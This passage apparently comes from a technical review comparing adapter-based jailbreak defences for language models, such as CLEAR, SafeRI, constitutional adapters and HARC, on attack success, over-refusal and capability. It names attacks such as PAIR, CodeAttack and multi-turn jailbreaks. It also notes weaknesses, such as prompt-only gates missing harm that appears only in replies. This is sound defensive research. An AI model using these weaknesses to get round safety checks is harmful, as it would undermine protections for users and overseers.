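CLEAR trains on WildJailbreak's four types of prompt. The gate should output 1 for the two harmful types and 0 for the two benign types. Its classification loss for one prompt is

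−w ln g for a harmful prompt, and −w ln(1 − g) for a harmless one

where the weight w depends on the type. Adversarial prompts get a larger weight than plain ones because the gate is more likely to confuse them.

A second loss compares every harmful prompt u in a batch with every harmless prompt s:

L_pair = max(0, m − (g_u − g_s))

This loss is zero once the harmful prompt's g exceeds the harmless prompt's by the margin m, which was 0.7 in one experiment. CLEAR weights the pairs in proportion to exp(β(g_s − g_u)), where β is a constant, so the pairs that the gate separates worst get the most weight.

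CLEAR trains the adapter only on harmful prompts paired with safe replies, using the ordinary refusal loss plus a penalty on the size of ΔW. This training doesn't teach the adapter to answer harmless prompts, so CLEAR relies on the gate to keep the adapter nearly off for them.

Training took 5 hours 9 minutes for Llama 3 8B on one GPU, about as long as retraining all the weights (5 hours 8 minutes) and longer than ordinary LoRA (3 hours 18 minutes). It used less than half as much memory as full retraining.

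### One harmless and one harmful prompt

Suppose a batch contains two adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak: the harmless one about left-handed people and the harmful one about a patient's therapy records. Both prompts have a weight of 2. This weight and the values of g are made up for illustration.

| Prompt | Target | g early in training | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0.3 | −2 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.71 |
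| Harmful | 1 | 0.6 | −2 ln 0.6 ≈ 1.02 |

The average classification loss is about 0.87. The two values of g differ by 0.3, so the pair loss is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Both losses fall as the gate lowers g for the harmless prompt and raises it for the harmful one. If the batch also contained a plain harmful prompt with g = 0.95, its pair loss with the harmless prompt would be 0.05. With β = 5, this pair would get about 15% of the weight and the original pair 85%.

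The adapter learns nothing from the harmless prompt. For the harmful prompt, the model runs with the adapter at strength 0.6, and training makes the safe reply more likely.

Suppose training has moved g to 0.04 for the harmless prompt and 0.93 for the harmful one. At some matrix, one number in Wh is 1.5 for both prompts, and the matching number in ΔWh is −0.8. The output for the harmless prompt is 1.5 − 0.04 × 0.8 ≈ 1.47, which is close to the base model's 1.5. The output for the harmful prompt is 1.5 − 0.93 × 0.8 ≈ 0.76. An always-on adapter would give 0.7 for both.

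### CLEAR's results

The table compares CLEAR with two other ways of training on WildJailbreak. GSM8K tests school mathematics. The column for unsafe XSTest prompts shows refusals of the 200 harmful requests that accompany XSTest's safe ones, so higher is better.

| Model and training | HarmBench ASR (%) | XSTest unsafe, refused (%) | XSTest safe, refused (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
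| Llama 3 8B, before | 32.25 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| All weights | 2.00 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| Always-on LoRA | 0.00 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| CLEAR | 0.50 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B, before | 9.50 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| All weights | 0.00 | 90.0 | 5.2 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
| Always-on LoRA | 1.00 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| CLEAR | 0.00 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

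On Llama, CLEAR cut the number of harmful answers from 129 to 2 out of 400 requests. This is good evidence that the adapter restores refusals, but it may not show how well the adapter resists jailbreaks. *CLEAR* names no jailbreak method for these runs, so the requests were probably made without one. It also reports no results on WildJailbreak's evaluation prompts, although it used that dataset for training.

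CLEAR solved 969 of GSM8K's 1,319 mathematics problems, compared with 880 for always-on LoRA. This gain of 6.7 percentage points is well supported, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 10.2. The base model solved 990, 21 more than CLEAR, but that difference could be due to chance.

On MMLU, however, CLEAR lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points, slightly more than either alternative did. If the gate's output had been close to zero on these questions, CLEAR would have scored almost the same as the base model, so the adapter must have been at least partly on for many harmless questions. One possible reason is that MMLU prompts, which each include five solved examples, look unlike anything in WildJailbreak.

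The always-on LoRA adapter also differs from CLEAR in more than the gate. It appears to have trained on replies to all four types of prompt, while CLEAR's adapter trained only on safe replies to harmful ones. Learning to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to harmless questions could itself have made the model worse at mathematics. Running CLEAR's adapter with g fixed at 1 would show how much the gate contributes, but *CLEAR* doesn't report this test.

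On Llama, over-refusals rose from 7 to 12 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which could be due to chance. On Gemma they rose from 12 to 24 (9.6%). That increase is probably real, since its 95% interval is 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. In a separate comparison of gate designs, a three-layer gate on Gemma refused 14.4% of safe prompts, so the rate may also vary between training runs.

These rates come from a phrase matcher that checks how each reply begins. WildJailbreak's example refusals often suggest an alternative, and the matcher would count a reply that opens with the alternative as an answer. This may explain why always-on LoRA on Llama gave no harmful answers on HarmBench yet seemed to refuse fewer of XSTest's unsafe prompts than the base model did.

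The pair loss was important. On Gemma, training the gate with the classification loss alone gave an ASR of 3.25%, a refusal rate of 14.4% on safe prompts and a GSM8K score of 36.85%, all worse than always-on LoRA.

*CLEAR* also ran the same tests on the published circuit breaker for Llama 3 8B. The circuit breaker's ASR was 15.5%, much higher than CLEAR's, and it stopped only about half of the harmful answers. However, it preserved capability better, scoring 76.35% on GSM8K and 66.21% on MMLU, and it refused 2.4% of safe prompts.

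### The gate compared with guard models

Guard models are separate safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 (about 8 billion parameters) and PromptGuard (about 279 million). *CLEAR* compares both with the gate on XSTest, counting a prompt as unsafe if g is above 0.5. It reports that the gate struck a favourable balance between catching unsafe prompts and leaving safe ones alone. PromptGuard labelled nearly every prompt unsafe, which the paper attributes to PromptGuard's different purpose of detecting attempts to override a model's instructions.

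The comparison somewhat favours the gate, because it was trained on labels for exactly this distinction, while the guard models were used without tuning. The 0.5 cut-off also hides partial mistakes. A harmless prompt with g = 0.45 counts as correctly classified, but the model answers it with the adapter at nearly half strength. The gate is small only because it reuses hidden states from a full pass through the main model.

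### Results on larger and smaller models

The team trained CLEAR on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The last two columns measure how well the gate separates safe from unsafe prompts. The ranking score is the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher g than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average gap is the difference in mean g between unsafe and safe prompts.

| Model | HarmBench ASR, before → after (%) | GSM8K, before → after (%) | Ranking score | Average gap in g |
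|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.50 → 0.25 | 31.46 → 32.60 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 1.5B | 6.25 → 0.25 | 51.40 → 51.71 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 3B | 15.50 → 0.25 | 63.23 → 62.85 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 7B | 29.00 → 2.00 | 82.18 → 82.18 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The gate ranks prompts better on larger models, presumably because their hidden states carry more information about harm. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.0% to 6.4% at 7B and from 16.4% to 20.8% at 3B.

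The gaps in g between safe and unsafe prompts are surprisingly small. On the 0.5B model, the adapter was only slightly stronger on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, yet almost all harmful answers disappeared and mathematics performance didn't suffer. Either the gate gave mathematics problems much lower scores than the safe prompts in this test, or the adapter does little damage even when it is on. In the second case, the gate would contribute less to preserving capability. Results for the Qwen models with the adapter always on would help to settle this, but *CLEAR* gives none.

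### Harm that appears only in the answer

The gate's only input is the prompt, and g stays fixed once the reply begins. If a prompt looks harmless but the reply turns harmful halfway through, the adapter stays almost off. *CLEAR* acknowledges that unsafe prompts with a low g can bypass the adapter.

Some jailbreaks seem well suited to exploit this. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR and CodeAttack both suppressed the harm signal in the prompt's hidden states, though the signal was strong in replies to PAIR. CLEAR's gate may detect some of these prompts because it is more flexible than a single harm direction and is trained on disguised requests, but it can't use evidence from the reply.

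*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by making the decision again at every token, in models that take both images and text. Before each new token, a classifier with only 8,194 parameters on Qwen3.5 9B reads the final hidden state. If it gives a probability above 0.8 that the reply is about to become unsafe, a LoRA adapter switches on for the next eight tokens. Each further warning restarts the count, so the adapter switches off after eight tokens without a warning.

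The training data for this adapter consists of harmful replies, each cut just before its first clearly risky token. After the cut comes a short change of direction, such as a statement that the model should stop, and then a safe continuation. The adapter learns to write the added part, and the classifier learns to recognise the hidden state at the cut.

Ma and colleagues tested the same adapter with its gate and always on, a comparison missing from *CLEAR*. On Qwen3.5 9B, the always-on adapter raised the average score on five safety tests from 86.56 to 89.41 but lowered the average on three general tests from 67.85 to 60.44. With the gate, the averages were 88.88 and 67.64, so the gate kept most of the safety gain and avoided nearly all of the loss on the general tests.

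They also checked that the classifier responds to the reply itself by giving it safe and unsafe reply openings for the same XSTest prompts. It caught 92% of the unsafe openings, and about 88.5% of its warnings were correct.

But the gate barely reduced PAIR's success rate. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time after one attempt and 24% to 25% after ten, with or without SafeRI. This is disappointing for a method that checks the reply. SafeRI's training examples came from a dataset of harmful questions about images, so its classifier may not recognise the replies that PAIR elicits. Checking every token also slows the model down. In a small test on 20 harmful prompts, each reply took 8.9 seconds with SafeRI, compared with 7.5 for the base model.

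### Training on written principles

The operator chooses the strength of a constitutional adapter. Unlike the training data for the other defences, the data for these adapters contains no harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, first trained adapters on successful jailbreaks and refused requests, but these adapters generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They then tried teaching good conduct in general, using documents based on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which is a long statement of the principles a model should follow.

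Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, produced the documents in four steps:

1. It extracted principles from the sections of the constitution.
2. It invented situations that put pressure on each principle.
3. It wrote a document about each situation, either a conversation in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma or a story about an AI character. It then revised the document against the constitution.
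4. It scored the documents for quality and consistency with the constitution, and filters removed the weak ones.

This gave about 18,000 documents with 45 million tokens, most of them in stories. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter to predict this text, using the version of Qwen3.5 4B without instruction tuning. The adapter covers one attention matrix in each of eight layers and has 212,992 parameters. They then added the adapter to the instruction-tuned version without further training.

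### Subtracting a control adapter

An adapter trained on such text learns its style as well as its principles. To remove the style, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second adapter on control documents. Opus 5 produced these in nearly the same way from a handbook on careful work, which covers subjects such as thoroughness and fixing mistakes and says nothing about ethics. The constitutional adapter is the difference between the two:

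W′ = W + s(ΔW_C − ΔW_K)

- ΔW_C is the change from the adapter trained on the constitution documents.
- ΔW_K is the change from the control adapter.
- s is the strength, which the operator chooses.

Suppose for some input the constitution adapter adds (0.6, 0.5) to a matrix's output and the control adapter adds (0.1, 0.5). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (0.5, 0), because the 0.5 in the second position comes from the style they share and cancels. The model multiplies this difference by s, so it adds (0.25, 0) at s = 0.5 and (0.625, 0) at s = 1.25. The difference between two rank-4 adapters has rank 8, so it is still an ordinary LoRA adapter.

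The control adapters on their own made most jailbreaks more successful. Subtracting a control adapter could therefore have improved safety simply by reversing that effect. To check, Lowet and Kurzeja applied the control adapters alone with s = −1. This also weakened the model's defences, so the benefit depends on combining the two adapters.

They built a second version that edits hidden states. At every layer and token, it adds

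s × max(0, w · h + b) × v

where h is the hidden state and w, b and v are trained. This resembles a rank-1 version of the adapter in Command-V, but it can't push in the opposite direction, and it acts on every token instead of only the last one in the prompt. The full defence again subtracts a control version.

### Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks

The comparison includes two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. One briefly tells the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other summarizes the constitution. The comparison also includes refusal steering, which adds a fixed refusal direction to the hidden state of every token.

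The table gives results for Qwen3.5 4B, calculated from the reported changes. The adapters have a strength of 1, and their figures are averages over three training runs. The single-turn column averages results over four fixed ways of disguising a request. The multi-turn column averages results over two attacks in which another model works towards the harmful request over many messages. XSTest counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

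| Defence | Single-turn, ASR (%) | PAIR, ASR (%) | Multi-turn, ASR (%) | XSTest safe, refused (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 44.3 | 97.1 | 5.0 | 45.8 |
| Safety system prompt | 13.0 | 26.2 | 93.1 | 10.3 | 44.4 |
| Constitution system prompt | 11.5 | 18.9 | 95.2 | 13.0 | 44.9 |
| Refusal steering | 10.9 | 3.7 | 89.5 | 15.1 | 43.9 |
| Constitution LoRA, nothing subtracted | 3.0 | 19.0 | 82.8 | 22.0 | 21.4 |
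| Constitutional adapter, LoRA | 3.9 | 3.1 | 67.0 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| Constitutional adapter, hidden states | 11.5 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 25.8 | 38.1 |

Both constitutional adapters did much better than the other defences against multi-turn attacks, even though neither was trained on jailbreaks, but about two thirds of these attacks still succeeded. Subtracting the control adapter had little effect on the success of single-turn attacks but accounted for about half of the LoRA version's gain against multi-turn ones.

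Lowet and Kurzeja describe the drop in capability as moderate. The LoRA version's drop in coding looks larger than that, since it solved 25.0% of the tasks compared with 45.8% for the base model. It also lost about 14 points on a test of tool use. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only two to four points. The hidden-state version lost less on coding, but its results varied more between training runs.

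The system prompts also protected the model less as the distance between them and the attack grew. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the two, and with enough text in between, the prompted model did worse than the unprompted one. The adapters, which act on every token, remained effective.

Lowet and Kurzeja tried three other models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The general pattern was similar, though the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

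### Defence and compliance at different strengths

Lowet and Kurzeja tested the constitutional adapters at strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and refusal steering at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the strength stopped more jailbreaks but also made the model comply with fewer harmless requests. The change was gradual, which helps an operator who wants a little more safety without suddenly blocking ordinary users.

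Against multi-turn jailbreaks, the LoRA version gave a better trade-off than refusal steering over the whole range tested. It also beat the system prompts, whose strength can't be adjusted. The hidden-state version stopped more multi-turn attacks than the alternatives only at a strength of 1 or more, where it refused more harmless requests. The advantage over other methods was clearest on multi-turn attacks because system prompts and refusal steering already stopped most single-turn ones.

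Lowet and Kurzeja measured only jailbreaks and over-refusal at each strength, not capability, so it is unclear whether a strength of 0.5 would avoid most of the coding loss.

The same strength can also have different effects in different adapters. Of the three LoRA versions, all at strength 1, one had an average multi-turn ASR of 72% and refused 12% of XSTest's safe prompts. Another, which differed only in its random seed for training, had an ASR of 56% and refused 40%. An operator would therefore need to measure the curve for each adapter before choosing a setting.

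### A gate or an operator's setting

A gate can respond to the first harmful prompt without a person having to notice it, and can leave the next user's harmless prompt alone. A strength set by an operator applies to every request the setting covers, so its side effects reach harmless requests too. However, the operator can use information that a single prompt doesn't contain, such as a user's repeated jailbreak attempts. CLEAR's experiments cover only single-turn conversations.

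Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a monitor could raise the adapter's strength for suspicious sessions or users, but they didn't test one. Suppose a monitor switches the LoRA version on for 2% of harmless sessions and 80% of multi-turn attacks. At the rates in the table, over-refusal on prompts like XSTest's would average 0.98 × 5.0 + 0.02 × 24.3 ≈ 5.4%, compared with 5.0% for the base model. The multi-turn ASR would be 0.8 × 67.0 + 0.2 × 97.1 ≈ 73%, compared with 97.1% for the base model. Most of the protection would remain, with little added over-refusal, if the monitor was this accurate and switched the adapter on early enough.

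Such a monitor does the same job as a gate, but over a whole session instead of one prompt. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) combined both kinds of control. Their adapters use the base model's internal states, and a developer can adjust their strength while the model is in use. When a safety classifier built in the same way set the strength according to context, safety on StrongREJECT's harmful requests improved by 93%, and the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench score. They report that the loss of performance was 8 percentage points smaller than with standard safety fine-tuning.

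An operator could add a manual setting to CLEAR by using W + sgΔW, where the operator chooses s and the gate still sets g. If the adapter caused too many refusals, lowering s would weaken it on every prompt. Raising s would do little for a harmful prompt that the gate had missed, because when g is 0.02, setting s to 2 only raises the adapter's strength to 0.04.

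## The defences compared on safety, over-refusal and capability

The fairest way to compare defences is for one team to train them all on the same models and run the same tests. Chua and colleagues did this for HARC and five alternatives, and HARC had the best overall balance of safety, over-refusal and capability. But at least one of the alternatives seems to have been badly set up, and another came closer to HARC than Chua and colleagues suggest. Results from separate papers can't be used to rank the defences, because even the undefended models' scores differ widely between papers.

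### HARC and five alternatives

The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Plain refusal training used the same data, adapter and number of steps as HARC, but only the ordinary loss on example replies. DPO trained an adapter on 3,000 pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe. Circuit breakers and RepBend also trained adapters. The fifth alternative, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds a refusal direction to the model's hidden states when a prompt meets a chosen condition, and involves no training.

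The attack score below is the average of the judge's ratings across PAIR, PAP, DeepInception and CodeAttack, rescaled to run from 0 (the model always declined) to 100 (the model always complied fully). The capability score is the average of five tests.

| Defence | Llama, attack score | Llama, XSTest refused (%) | Llama, capability | Qwen, attack score | Qwen, XSTest refused (%) | Qwen, capability |
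|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Refusal training | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 64.5 | 32.4 | 16.5 | 70.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 66.6 | 50.9 | 5.7 | 70.1 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 55.1 | 1.9 | 100.0 | 46.2 |
| CAST | 35.5 | 28.3 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 12.6 | 69.8 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |
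| HARC, then DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 66.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 | 71.1 |

The comparison between HARC and plain refusal training is the most reliable, because only the loss differs. HARC had a lower attack score, much less over-refusal and higher capability on both models. Refusal training made CodeAttack more effective, raising its score from 35.0 to 45.5 on Llama and from 41.7 to 50.5 on Qwen.

The other comparisons are less even. HARC trained for 4,000 steps of 24 examples, or 96,000 examples counting repeats. DPO went through its 3,000 pairs once, and the circuit breaker for Llama trained on 2,400 examples. More training wouldn't necessarily have helped these methods, but the results in the table reflect the particular training runs as much as the methods. Chua and colleagues repeated HARC with three random seeds and found little variation, but ran each alternative only once.

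CAST probably had the least suitable set-up. It used the demonstration settings from its software library, and the described set-up includes a refusal direction but no condition for applying it. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 58.0% with CAST, so the steering was probably active on harmless prompts too.

### Why RepBend refused nearly everything

With RepBend, Llama refused 87.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts and Qwen refused all of them. Some of these "refusals" may have been nonsense, because the judge was told to count off-topic and empty replies as refusals. The capability scores also suggest nonsense replies. Qwen followed only 0.4% of IFEval's instructions, down from 53.6%, and its conversation score fell from 82.4 to 10.0 out of 100. Yet it scored 76.3% on MMLU and 79.6% on school mathematics, almost the same as before. Those two tests put solved examples before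 each question, which may have made the prompts different enough from ordinary chat messages for the model to answer normally.

Yousefpour and colleagues found only modest side effects when they used their own method on Llama 3 8B. Chua and colleagues had to rewrite the training code because the published script didn't work with their software, and the loss they describe, unlike the original, squares the distances that the hidden states move. In the earlier two-number example, the move from (4, −3) to (40, −30) then lowers RepBend's second term by about 1,240 instead of 22, so the loss rewards further movement much more strongly. If the code matches that formula, the squaring could explain the damage. Either way, the result shows that RepBend can fail badly, but it is weak evidence about how well RepBend works when properly tuned.

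Even this version didn't stop CodeAttack on Llama, where the score fell only from 35.0 to 29.5. A model can refuse nearly every prompt that sounds alarming and still answer a harmful request that looks like a programming task.

### Why circuit breakers were weak on Qwen

Circuit breakers cut the attack score by 72% on Llama but by only 19% on Qwen, where they had no effect on the DeepInception attack. The settings used for Llama had worked poorly on Qwen, so Chua and colleagues increased the strength of the loss, trained for 500 steps instead of 150 and used batches four times as large. They also tried a second pair of layers.

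Assogba and colleagues' circuit breakers, also trained for 500 steps, made the same Qwen model much safer, so the weak result isn't a general property of Qwen. One possible cause is where the adapter was placed. The original method modifies every layer from 0 to 20, but the adapter in the HARC comparison may have modified only layers 10 and 20, depending on how its description is read. Another possible cause is the training data. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful replies, but this comparison took its harmful examples from WildJailbreak, which pairs harmful prompts with refusals. The team doesn't say whether it replaced those refusals. Neither explanation is complete, because apparently the same setup worked well on Llama.

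### Why adding DPO helped one model and hurt the other

Adding DPO to HARC cut the attack score on Llama to 1.5 but nearly doubled it on Qwen, and Chua and colleagues don't explain the difference. The scores for each attack on Qwen give some clues:

| Qwen2.5 7B | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO | 34.5 | 39.7 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
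| HARC, then DPO | 35.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 |

On PAIR, the combined model did about as badly as the model trained with DPO alone. The most likely explanation is that DPO partly overwrote HARC's training. The DPO stage does nothing to maintain the link between the harm and refusal signals, and HARC's changes are easy to undo with more training. DPO alone protected Llama well, with a score of 6.7, so losing some of HARC's effect would have mattered little. On Qwen, DPO alone scored 32.4, so it was a poor replacement for whatever was lost.

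This doesn't explain the CodeAttack result, where the combination did better than either of its parts alone. Measuring the harm and refusal signals again after the DPO stage would show whether the link had weakened.

### Does every alternative get worse at something?

Chua and colleagues claim that HARC is the only method that doesn't fall below the base model on average safety, over-refusal or capability. The claim is true of the reported averages, but several of the differences are too small to support it.

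The clearest example is circuit breakers on Llama, which made the model safer and slightly lowered its average refusal rate over XSTest and CoCoNot. They fail the comparison only because average capability fell from 66.8 to 66.6. A drop of 0.2 points in an average of five tests equals two or three extra mistakes on a single test of 250 questions. If the two models had answered separate questions, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 3.3 points. They answered the same questions, so the true margin is probably smaller, but 0.2 points is still negligible.

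On Qwen, circuit breakers reduced capability by 1.3 points and HARC followed by DPO reduced it by 0.3. Neither increased average over-refusal. Both capability losses could be due to chance, as could all of CAST's losses on Qwen, although CAST did little to stop attacks there.

The claim holds for the rest. Refusal training more than doubled XSTest refusals on both models. DPO more than quadrupled them on Llama and raised them by 7.4 points on Qwen (95% interval 1.3 to 13.6). RepBend clearly got worse on both models, as did CAST on Llama.

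HARC still compares well with circuit breakers. On Qwen, its attack score was much lower, 13.3 against 50.9, with no sign of more over-refusal. On Llama, its attack score was only slightly lower, but it refused 8 XSTest prompts while circuit breakers refused 26, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On CoCoNot, Llama refused 12 prompts with HARC and 8 with circuit breakers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

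### Results on AdvBench and WildJailbreak

The HARC comparison used JailbreakBench requests, so results on AdvBench and WildJailbreak have to come from other papers. The table below includes three recent defences not discussed above.

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to reason about safety only when a prompt looks like a jailbreak. In the first stage, a larger model writes out its reasoning about 10,000 harmful requests, and the small model learns to imitate that reasoning. The second stage trains the small model to reason before answering 1,500 WildJailbreak prompts of a kind that had jailbroken it, and to respond directly to plain harmful requests and ordinary tasks. EASE fine-tunes the model itself rather than training an adapter.

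The second defence, dynamic deep prompt optimisation (DDPO), comes from *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and is unrelated to DPO. A small network computes a new vector from the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer, and the model's later layers process this vector as if it were an extra token. The model's own weights stay frozen, so DDPO is an adapter in the sense used here, although it isn't LoRA.

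*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later introduced another adapter, of the same name. Each attention layer has many heads, which gather information from the tokens in parallel. AttentionSwitch selects 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a number between 1/5 and 5, which it computes separately for every prompt token. On Llama 3.1 8B, it has only about 26,000 trained parameters.

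| Defence | Adapter? | Model | Test prompts | Judge | Attacks that worked, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on SafeEdit refusals | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak, 2,000 | Llama Guard 2 | 18.30 → 0.45 |
| Refusal adapter moved by Command-V | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak, 2,000 | Llama Guard 3 | 36.85 → 20.40 |
| LoRA that matches failed jailbreaks | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak sample, 1,988 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46 → 7 |
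| EASE | No | Llama 3.2 3B | WildJailbreak, 2,000 | Llama Guard 3 | 32.50 → 3.35 |
| EASE | No | Llama 3.2 3B | AdvBench, 50, with PAIR | Llama Guard 3 | 36 → 0 |
| DDPO | Yes | Llama 3 8B | AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, 2,070, nine attack types | Not named | 6.77 → 0.77 |
| AttentionSwitch | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B | The same three sets and WildJailbreak, 2,115, nine attack types | WildGuard | 12.53 → 0.57 |

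The final column can't be used to rank these defences. Those in the first three rows all start from Llama 3.1 8B and were tested on WildJailbreak prompts, yet the attack success rate before any defence ranges from 18.30% to 46%. The judges differ, and the third row also uses different prompts. The last two rows combine several prompt sets without giving separate results, so they don't show how well either method does on AdvBench or WildJailbreak alone. The AttentionSwitch figures are the share of harmful prompts that the model didn't reject, which is slightly different from attack success rate.

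Comparisons within each paper are more informative. On WildJailbreak, Shi and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training left jailbreak success rates of 12.73% to 23.26% on their three small models, while EASE left 3.35% to 6.90%. This test favours EASE somewhat, because its training included WildJailbreak prompts and used the same version of Llama Guard to filter the replies. The AdvBench results better show whether the protection carries over. Across three kinds of jailbreak and three models, EASE reduced success rates from 12%–44% to 0%–6%. With only 50 prompts, though, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

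Shi and colleagues report no over-refusal test. They found that the model never used safety reasoning on their general tests, but used it on about 80% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. Its training included no harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so it might well use safety reasoning on those too and then refuse them.

DDPO's effect on Llama's MMLU score differed widely between two papers by the same team. In the original paper, DDPO lowered Llama 3 8B's score by about two points, from 65.46 to 63.53. When Obidov and colleagues used it as a baseline for AttentionSwitch, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 53.13 to 34.33. Both the model version and the training data had changed. OpenChat and Vicuna had no such loss in either paper, so the problem may be specific to Llama 3.1.

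LoRA performed very poorly in the same paper. After training on 120 examples, half of them harmful, the LoRA models scored between 24 and 29 on MMLU, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The Llama model also rejected fewer attacks than it had before training. But Mou and colleagues' LoRA adapter, trained on 4,000 refusals, barely lowered the same Llama model's MMLU score, so the poor results probably come from the small dataset or the training settings. In most cases, training on 120 examples did more damage than training on 30, which suggests that the training ran for too many steps at too high a learning rate.

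### A million prompts

Percentages can hide how many people a defence affects. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts, 20,000 are harmless but borderline and 979,000 are ordinary. The jailbreaks are split equally among the four attacks in the HARC comparison, and the borderline prompts resemble those in XSTest. The calculation uses the Llama results and treats an attack score of 9.2 as a 9.2% success rate, although it is a mean rating.

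| Llama 3.1 8B | Successful attacks | Attacks newly stopped | Borderline prompts refused | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 430 | – | 2,180 | – |
| DPO | 67 | 363 | 9,760 | +7,580 |
| HARC | 92 | 338 | 700 | −1,480 |

DPO stops 25 more attacks than HARC but refuses 9,060 more harmless prompts, or about 362 for each extra attack it stops. Few operators would accept that many mistaken refusals to prevent one rude joke, but many would accept them to prevent one set of working instructions for a weapon.

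The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If the borderline prompts resembled CoCoNot's instead, DPO would refuse 4,420 and HARC 1,620, so DPO would make 112 more mistaken refusals for each extra attack it stopped. If every jailbreak were a CodeAttack prompt, DPO would stop 133 more attacks than HARC and mistakenly refuse about 68 more XSTest-style prompts for each one. If every jailbreak used PAP's persuasive rewriting, HARC would stop 30 more attacks than DPO and still refuse fewer harmless prompts.

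The 979,000 ordinary prompts could matter more than either of the smaller groups. A defence that refused 0.1 percentage points more of them would add 979 refusals, more than twice the number of attacks either defence stops. A test on a few hundred prompts can't detect such a small increase.

In this example, HARC followed by DPO would result in 15 successful attacks and 2,000 refusals, which is better than DPO alone. On Qwen, the same combination would let through about twice as many attacks as HARC alone.

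### Comparing defences at equal over-refusal

Developers can make most defences stricter or more lenient by changing the training data, the number of training steps or the adapter's strength. Such a defence has a range of possible results, but a table usually shows only one. If one defence refuses 5% of harmless prompts and another refuses 40%, the second may stop more attacks only because its developers chose a stricter setting.

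A deliberately silly defence makes this clearer. Suppose an operator adds a random filter that refuses a share f of all prompts, whatever they ask. If the original model has an attack score of a and refuses a share r of harmless prompts, the new values are

a′ = a(1 − f)

r′ = r + f(1 − r)

HARC on Llama has an attack score a of 9.2 and an XSTest refusal rate r of 0.035. Adding a random filter with f = 0.469 raises XSTest refusals to 48.8%, the same as DPO's, and lowers the attack score to 9.2 × 0.531 ≈ 4.9, compared with 6.7 for DPO. So if XSTest were the only measure of over-refusal, HARC with the random filter would beat DPO, even though the filter ignores the content of the prompt. DPO's lower attack score in the original table is therefore no evidence that it recognises attacks better than HARC.

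The result is different on CoCoNot. To match DPO's 22.1% refusal rate there, HARC needs a random-refusal filter with f = 0.152, which lowers its attack score only to 7.8. DPO scores 6.7, so by this measure it does better than HARC with random refusals added. Two defences can have equal over-refusal on one set of harmless prompts and very different rates on another, so a fair comparison needs more than one set.

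Beating a random filter is a weak test, but it can help when papers report only one setting. With 120 training examples, AttentionSwitch failed to reject 0.95% of attacks on average over five models and refused 13.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts. DDPO failed to reject 2.7% of attacks and refused 9.3% of the harmless prompts. If a random filter were added to DDPO to raise its refusals of harmless prompts to 13.0%, it would still fail to reject 2.6% of attacks. Extra random refusals therefore can't account for all of AttentionSwitch's advantage, but a stricter version of DDPO might still match it.

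A better method is to train or run each defence at several settings, then compare attack success at the same over-refusal rate, say 5%. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they compared circuit breakers with a classifier, and Lowet and Kurzeja tested their constitutional adapters at four strengths. Developers should choose the settings on separate prompts. They should also set a limit on capability loss, since a defence could otherwise meet the over-refusal target while ruining the model's ability to do mathematics.

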